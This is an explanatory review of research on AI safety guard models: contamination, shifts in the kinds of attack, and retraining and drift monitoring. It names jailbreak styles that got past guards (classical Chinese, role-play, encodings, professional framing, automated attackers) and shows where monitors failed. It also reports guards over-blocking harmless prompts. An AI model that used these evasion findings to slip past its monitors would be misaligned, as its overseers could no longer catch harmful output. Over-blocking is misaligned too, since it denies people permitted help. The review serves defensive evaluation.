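If developers trained a guard on a public collection of jailbreaks, testing it on the same collection partly measures what it has memorized. Researchers call this contamination, and outsiders can seldom prove it without seeing the training data.

Scores can be too high even when no test prompt appears in the training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text and trained probes on language models' activations to tell the two apart. When every dataset contributed to both training and testing, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin instead tested each dataset with a probe trained only on the others, this fell to 91.2%, which made wrongly ordered pairs 22 times as common.

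The probes had partly learned to recognize the datasets. Six contained only attacks and five only harmless text, such as Enron emails, so a probe could do well by treating anything resembling an Enron email as harmless. The problem also affected mixed datasets. On one that was half malicious, accuracy was 25.4 percentage points lower when the probe had not trained on any of it. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight, but none closed the gap. The experiment mainly concerns probes, but a guard model trained and tested on the same public collections could learn similar shortcuts.

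Guard models' scores also vary widely between public tests. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six guards on nine sets of harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught 97.2% of the prompts in HarmBench but 31.2% of those in JailbreakHub, while Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% in HarmBench and 52.0% in S-Eval. A developer who tested only on HarmBench would therefore think both guards nearly perfect. Average recall across the six guards ranged from 54.0% for ShieldGemma to 89.0% for YuFeng-XGuard, which was released in 2026.

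### New wording for a known harm

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts phrased harmful requests in professional language, such as that of a corporate security check or a research project. Qwen3Guard, the most accurate model overall, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones.

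The public set also had more harmless prompts, about 500 compared with 10 in the new set, so a guard that allows nearly everything scores higher there regardless of how well it recognizes attacks. Young reports each model's overall accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts, so readers can estimate how many harmful prompts each model caught in each set.

| Guard model | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
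|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | About 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | About 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | About 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19–27% |

The last column gives ranges because the result depends on how each model judged the 10 harmless new prompts. Llama Guard's 26-point fall in accuracy mostly disappears in this column because it caught few harmful prompts in either set. Granite Guardian 3.2 has the smallest gap, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts and was wrong about a third of the harmless ones. In 11% of cases it replied to the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. The fall remains large for the top three models in the table.

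Young suspects contamination but can't show that it caused the fall. The new prompts are also more ambiguous. One asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). A student might well ask that, so allowing it isn't clearly a mistake. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but the prompts came from the study itself and used framing that Young expected to get past the guards. The result is good evidence that these guards rely on explicit signs of harm, but weaker evidence that they had memorized the public prompts.

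The surrounding text can change a guard's verdict even when the request stays the same. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested the effect of adding retrieved documents to a user's question, as many business chatbots do. The added documents reversed 3% to 24% of the verdicts on questions, depending on the guard, and 10.9% on average. Llama Guard 4's verdicts changed most often. On average, 72% of the reversals turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. An operator who tests a guard on bare questions and then uses it on questions with documents added creates this distribution shift without any attacker.

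### New styles of attack

In early 2025, the AI safety organisation CeSIA compared specialized guard products with general-purpose language models. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes the benchmark it used, BELLS, which has 990 plainly worded prompts and more than 5,000 disguised versions. A third of the plain prompts are harmless, a third borderline and a third harmful. The general models received only a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign, but they scored higher overall than the specialized products.

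The mistakes suggest that the products had learned what certain attacks look like. LLM Guard, for example, did well on some elaborately disguised prompts but caught none of those in simple encodings such as base64. Some products flagged every question written in a known jailbreak template, including a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but missed plainly worded questions about making a bomb. The BELLS score doesn't penalise products for flagging harmless questions in jailbreak templates, because it counts false positives only on plainly worded prompts.

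The comparison is less informative about the guard models in Young's tests. One of the products, Prompt Guard, is designed to detect jailbreaks, so it isn't mainly meant to catch plainly worded harmful questions. CeSIA tested Llama Guard 4 only on plain prompts, and the general models did better on those. General models also cost more to run, and having a large chatbot check every prompt it receives could roughly double its computing cost.

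Some guards look better in a test by Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. They studied a guard that the security company Sangfor sells to businesses. Between April and June 2026, they identified three new attack styles and three new kinds of harm that this guard handled badly, and built test sets mostly from customers' traffic. They then ran other guards on the same sets without retraining them. The table gives F1 scores.

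| Test set | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard 8B | YuFeng-XGuard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New style: classical Chinese | 59.5 | 93.4 | 89.0 |
| New style: role-play | 68.3 | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| New style: mathematical notation | 52.2 | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| New harm: misinformation about territory | 0.9 | 21.2 | 10.6 |
| New harm: physically dangerous misinformation | 66.7 | 55.4 | 88.8 |
| New harm: help with gambling | 28.8 | 63.2 | 84.2 |
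| Average of six general benchmarks | 73.2 | 85.6 | 88.4 |

Qwen3Guard averaged 85.8 on the new styles, about the same as on the general benchmarks, which is surprising after its poor result in Young's test. This may be because a disguised request still contains harmful content that some guards can recognise, whereas many of Young's prompts never state the harm. Language probably matters too, since Ming and colleagues attribute part of Llama Guard's poor result to its focus on English.

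A high F1 score can hide many wrongful blocks. The error rates that Ming and colleagues report for Sangfor's guard imply that about two thirds of the role-play test set was harmful, so a guard that blocked everything would score about 80. Qwen3Guard scored only a little higher, at 86.3. Before retraining, Sangfor's guard scored 84.1 even though it wrongly flagged 67% of the harmless role-plays, because it caught 97% of the harmful ones. Like the products that flagged the hot chocolate recipe, it had treated the role-play style itself as a sign of harm.

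The score of 93 for classical Chinese is harder to dismiss, because a guard that blocked everything would score that high only if nearly nine tenths of the test set were harmful. However, Qwen3Guard scored only 61.1 when Ming and colleagues reproduced a published attack that also used classical Chinese, so doing well on one example of a style doesn't guarantee that a guard can handle others.

All of these tests use fixed prompts, and a persistent attacker is much harder to stop. Qi and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 60 tries at each HarmBench request. Qwen3Guard had caught 98.2% of HarmBench's original prompts, but the attacker got 99.7% of the requests past it, with fewer than three tries on average.

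### Kinds of harm missing from training

On the three new kinds of harm in Sangfor's traffic, Qwen3Guard's average F1 score was 46.6, far below its average for new attack styles. Its score for gambling was about what a guard would get by blocking everything. YuFeng-XGuard did much better on gambling and dangerous misinformation, but it also failed on misinformation about territory.

A guard can score low here even if it understood the text. Whether a claim about who owns a territory is misinformation depends on whose position the operator wants to enforce, and helping someone gamble is legal in many places. Ming and colleagues ran each guard with its standard instructions, so a guard could follow its own policy correctly and still get these cases wrong. It couldn't infer from general knowledge which extra rules a customer had chosen. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models avoid part of this problem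 because an operator can give them the new rule in writing.

Guards can do better on a new rule when it is similar to the rules they were trained on. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested guards on a rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the reply gives no harmful details. Llama Guard 3 and another classifier, Beaver, had not been trained on this rule. On one dataset, the share of violations they caught was about 12 percentage points lower for this rule than for the rules they had been trained on. WildGuard, whose training covered the rule, caught 91% of violations. The drop was much smaller than for territorial claims, perhaps because the request in such a conversation is usually harmful under the old rules too.

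### Retraining from a few examples

An operator who finds a gap can retrain the guard. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed doing this after only a handful of successful attacks. A language model takes one example and writes up to 1,000 similar attacks with different harmful aims. The guard then trains on these and ordinary user prompts.

The researchers tested this on Llama Guard 2 with six attack styles. After they had seen one example of each style, attacks of the same kind succeeded 99.6% less often on average, and altered versions 93.6% less often. Without the generated attacks, the average success rate across both groups was 12%, compared with 1.3% when the guard trained on the full set.

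The altered attacks were similar to those in training. For one style of attack, the guard trained on requests written in a simple letter-substitution cipher and was then tested on requests in Morse code. This is a fair test of how the guard handles changes to a known method, but not of whether it recognizes a new one.

Retraining hardly increased refusals of harmless prompts, but the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard had partly adapted to that collection, so refusals may rise more on other harmless prompts, as Fomin's experiment would predict. They also point out that rapid response works only if someone notices the attack quickly and a few successes do little damage. It can't prevent the harm if a single early answer gives someone a working weapon.

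Ming and colleagues applied the same idea to live traffic. Customers, security staff or a program that looks for unusual clusters of conversations flag a possible new threat, and people then confirm it and supply at least 30 examples. Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples of the same type, and another program keeps mainly those that are difficult for the current guard to classify. A typical update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The system dealt with 14 of the 15 threats that arose in two months. It failed on attacks in a language for which the models wrote poor examples.

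Sangfor added the threats one at a time, so the results also show whether learning about earlier threats helped with the next one. The scores are again F1.

| Threat, in the order Sangfor added it | Before any update | Just before its own update | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
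| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The guard learned to recognise each threat well, but this gave it little protection against the next one. After five updates, two of them on other attack styles, its score on attacks written in mathematical notation had risen by only 10.7 points. Training on that style then raised the score by another 28.3 points.

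The guard retained its earlier abilities after the updates. Its average on the six general benchmarks rose from 85.3 to 86.8, because Sangfor retrained it each time on all the data it had kept. False positives fell from 66.9% to 1.7% on role-play and from 17.8% to 1.5% on gambling, because the training data included harmless examples in the same style or on the same subject. The shift was real, but Sangfor helped to write the paper, and the test cases came from the same traffic as the training examples. Another company's customers might phrase the same threats differently.

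Training against a wider range of attacks may help more with unfamiliar ones. Qi and colleagues repeatedly retrained Qwen3Guard on attacks that an automated opponent aimed at the model's current weaknesses, and excluded some families of attack from training. As the opponent's collection grew from 50 strategies to 200, the success rate of the excluded families fell from 54% to 26%. When the opponent kept using the same 50 strategies, it fell only to 49%. This is better evidence of general learning than Sangfor's results, although every attack was artificial and about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones still worked.

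The guard again needed harmless examples in its training data to avoid blocking too many harmless prompts. The finished guard allowed 80% of harmless but sensitive prompts. A version trained on harmless prompts only in their plain form allowed 59%, and one trained on no harmless prompts allowed 25%. Both of these versions caught more harmful prompts than the finished guard, so an operator who measured only how many harmful prompts were missed would have chosen one of the worse versions.

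### Letting a guard label its own training data

Using the classifier's own verdicts as labels would remove the need to confirm each threat. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime* on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When the detector was retrained each week on its own labels for the new prompts, it missed 0.3% on average, compared with 4% without retraining. Both averages were measured at a false positive rate of one in every thousand harmless prompts.

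This feedback loop helped because the detector labelled every prompt, including those it would have blocked, and most jailbreaks changed gradually. If the detector recognises this week's version of a jailbreak, training on that version can prepare it for a slightly different one next week. It can't learn this way from an attack it confidently labels harmless, and Piet and colleagues found that the method fails on completely new attacks. The prompts were real, but the researchers simulated when some of them appeared, based on their popularity on a website that collected jailbreaks.

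The researchers built a second system to find attacks that the detector missed. It separates the disguise in a suspected jailbreak from the request, attaches the disguise to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a chatbot answers them. The system found some new attacks without any labels, but it also produced more false alarms, so the researchers suggest using it to alert people rather than to label training data automatically.

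### Noticing that a guard has started to fail

Sandoval and Topcu developed a method that corrects a guard's verdicts and detects a shift at the same time. Small probes use the guard's activations to estimate the probability that its verdict conflicts with the operator's policy. One probe checks "safe" verdicts, which are wrong only if they miss harm, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts, which are wrong only if they block something harmless. The system reverses any verdict that is more likely wrong than right.

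The probes need labelled examples of the operator's policy, which GPT-5 Nano supplied in the experiments. In one test, the probes caught 70% of the harmful items that Llama Guard 3 had missed, but raised the share of harmless items wrongly blocked from 4.9% to 8.0%. Across three guards and two datasets, the change in that share ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.0.

The operator can also use the same estimates to detect new kinds of harm. The researchers left ten categories out of the probes' training and added them to recorded traffic one at a time, gradually raising each one's share of the traffic from zero to 30%. They ran the test ten times per category on Llama Guard 3, and the system raised an alarm in all 100 runs. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no new category. Although these categories were new to the probes, Llama Guard's own training may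 have included some of them.

A real shift might also be much smaller than the simulated ones. When the alarm typically went off, the new category made up 11.5% of traffic, and about 420 of its items had already arrived. In OpenAI's sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm. A new harm that stayed that rare might never set off the alarm.

After each alarm, the researchers obtained up to 1,200 labels to retrain the probes, plus 300 to check the result. In 79 of 100 cases the retrained system met their standard, with a median of 600 labels. The standard allowed the rates of missed harm and wrongful blocks to each be up to five percentage points higher than before the shift. In 35 of those 79 cases, retraining didn't increase the share of harm the system caught, so many of the successes showed only that the damage was within the allowed limit.

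The monitor itself could also drift as it adapted to harmful traffic. After each successful repair, the researchers added the new category to what the monitor treated as normal, and each update made it less sensitive to the next change. Five longer trials introduced one new category after another, and two of them ended when a later category caused no alarm.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) focuses on which examples to retrain on after a shift. Its classifier judges online comments and is much smaller than most guard models. When any of several warning signs passes a limit, the system selects 800 labelled comments. Most are toxic comments the classifier is likely to miss, and the rest are harmless comments it is likely to flag and comments it is unsure about.

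| Test | Toxic comments caught, before and after | Harmless comments flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments from the same collection | 84.5%, 87.8% | 21.5%, 21.1% |
| Comments written to fool classifiers | 71.1%, 85.2% | 63%, 71% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy and miss rates that Xin and colleagues report. The first test involves a real change over time, and the classifier improved there without more false positives. The second test compares two different datasets, and there the classifier already flagged most harmless comments and then flagged even more. The results don't cover the older data, so they don't show whether the classifier got worse on it.

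The method also needs more than 800 labels, because it can only pick the toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss from comments that are already labelled. In the second test, it chose from about 1,500 labelled comments and used another 1,500 to set the threshold. Xin and colleagues report that this selection beat choosing 800 comments at random, but their figures for random selection contradict each other, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

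### Predicting errors when nobody may read the traffic

Some companies promise customers that staff won't read their conversations, so those companies can't label live traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether a separate model could predict a guard's mistakes using labels from other datasets. It used three guards and 13 public datasets, holding out each dataset in turn. Granite Guardian was correct about 58% of the time, Qwen3Guard 68% and gpt-oss-safeguard 69%. Many of the datasets contained instructions hidden in documents or emails, which may partly explain the low scores.

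GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples from the other datasets, judged whether each verdict was correct. Its best versions were right 84%, 79% and 83% of the time. A guard answers only yes or no, so predicting that its verdict is wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict. The result therefore largely repeats the BELLS finding that a capable general model can outperform a specialized guard. Reversing every verdict that GPT-5.4 marked wrong would also introduce new mistakes. For Qwen3Guard, about 43% of the verdicts that the best version marked wrong were right.

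Smaller models gave a probability for each verdict, but these probabilities were off by 20 percentage points or more on average, so they were too inaccurate to estimate how often a guard fails on new traffic. They were more useful for ranking verdicts. With the best model for each guard, an operator who accepted only the verdicts with the highest probabilities could keep between 38% and 52% of all verdicts at an error rate of 15%. The operator could send the rest to a stronger model if privacy rules allow it.

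The strictest privacy rules forbid even another model from reading the text. For that case, Faulkner and colleagues replaced each prompt with a scrambled numerical fingerprint. Predictions from the fingerprints improved accuracy by at most 3.1 percentage points and slightly reduced it for Qwen3Guard. The datasets varied but came from published research, so the experiment doesn't show how any version would perform on customers' conversations.
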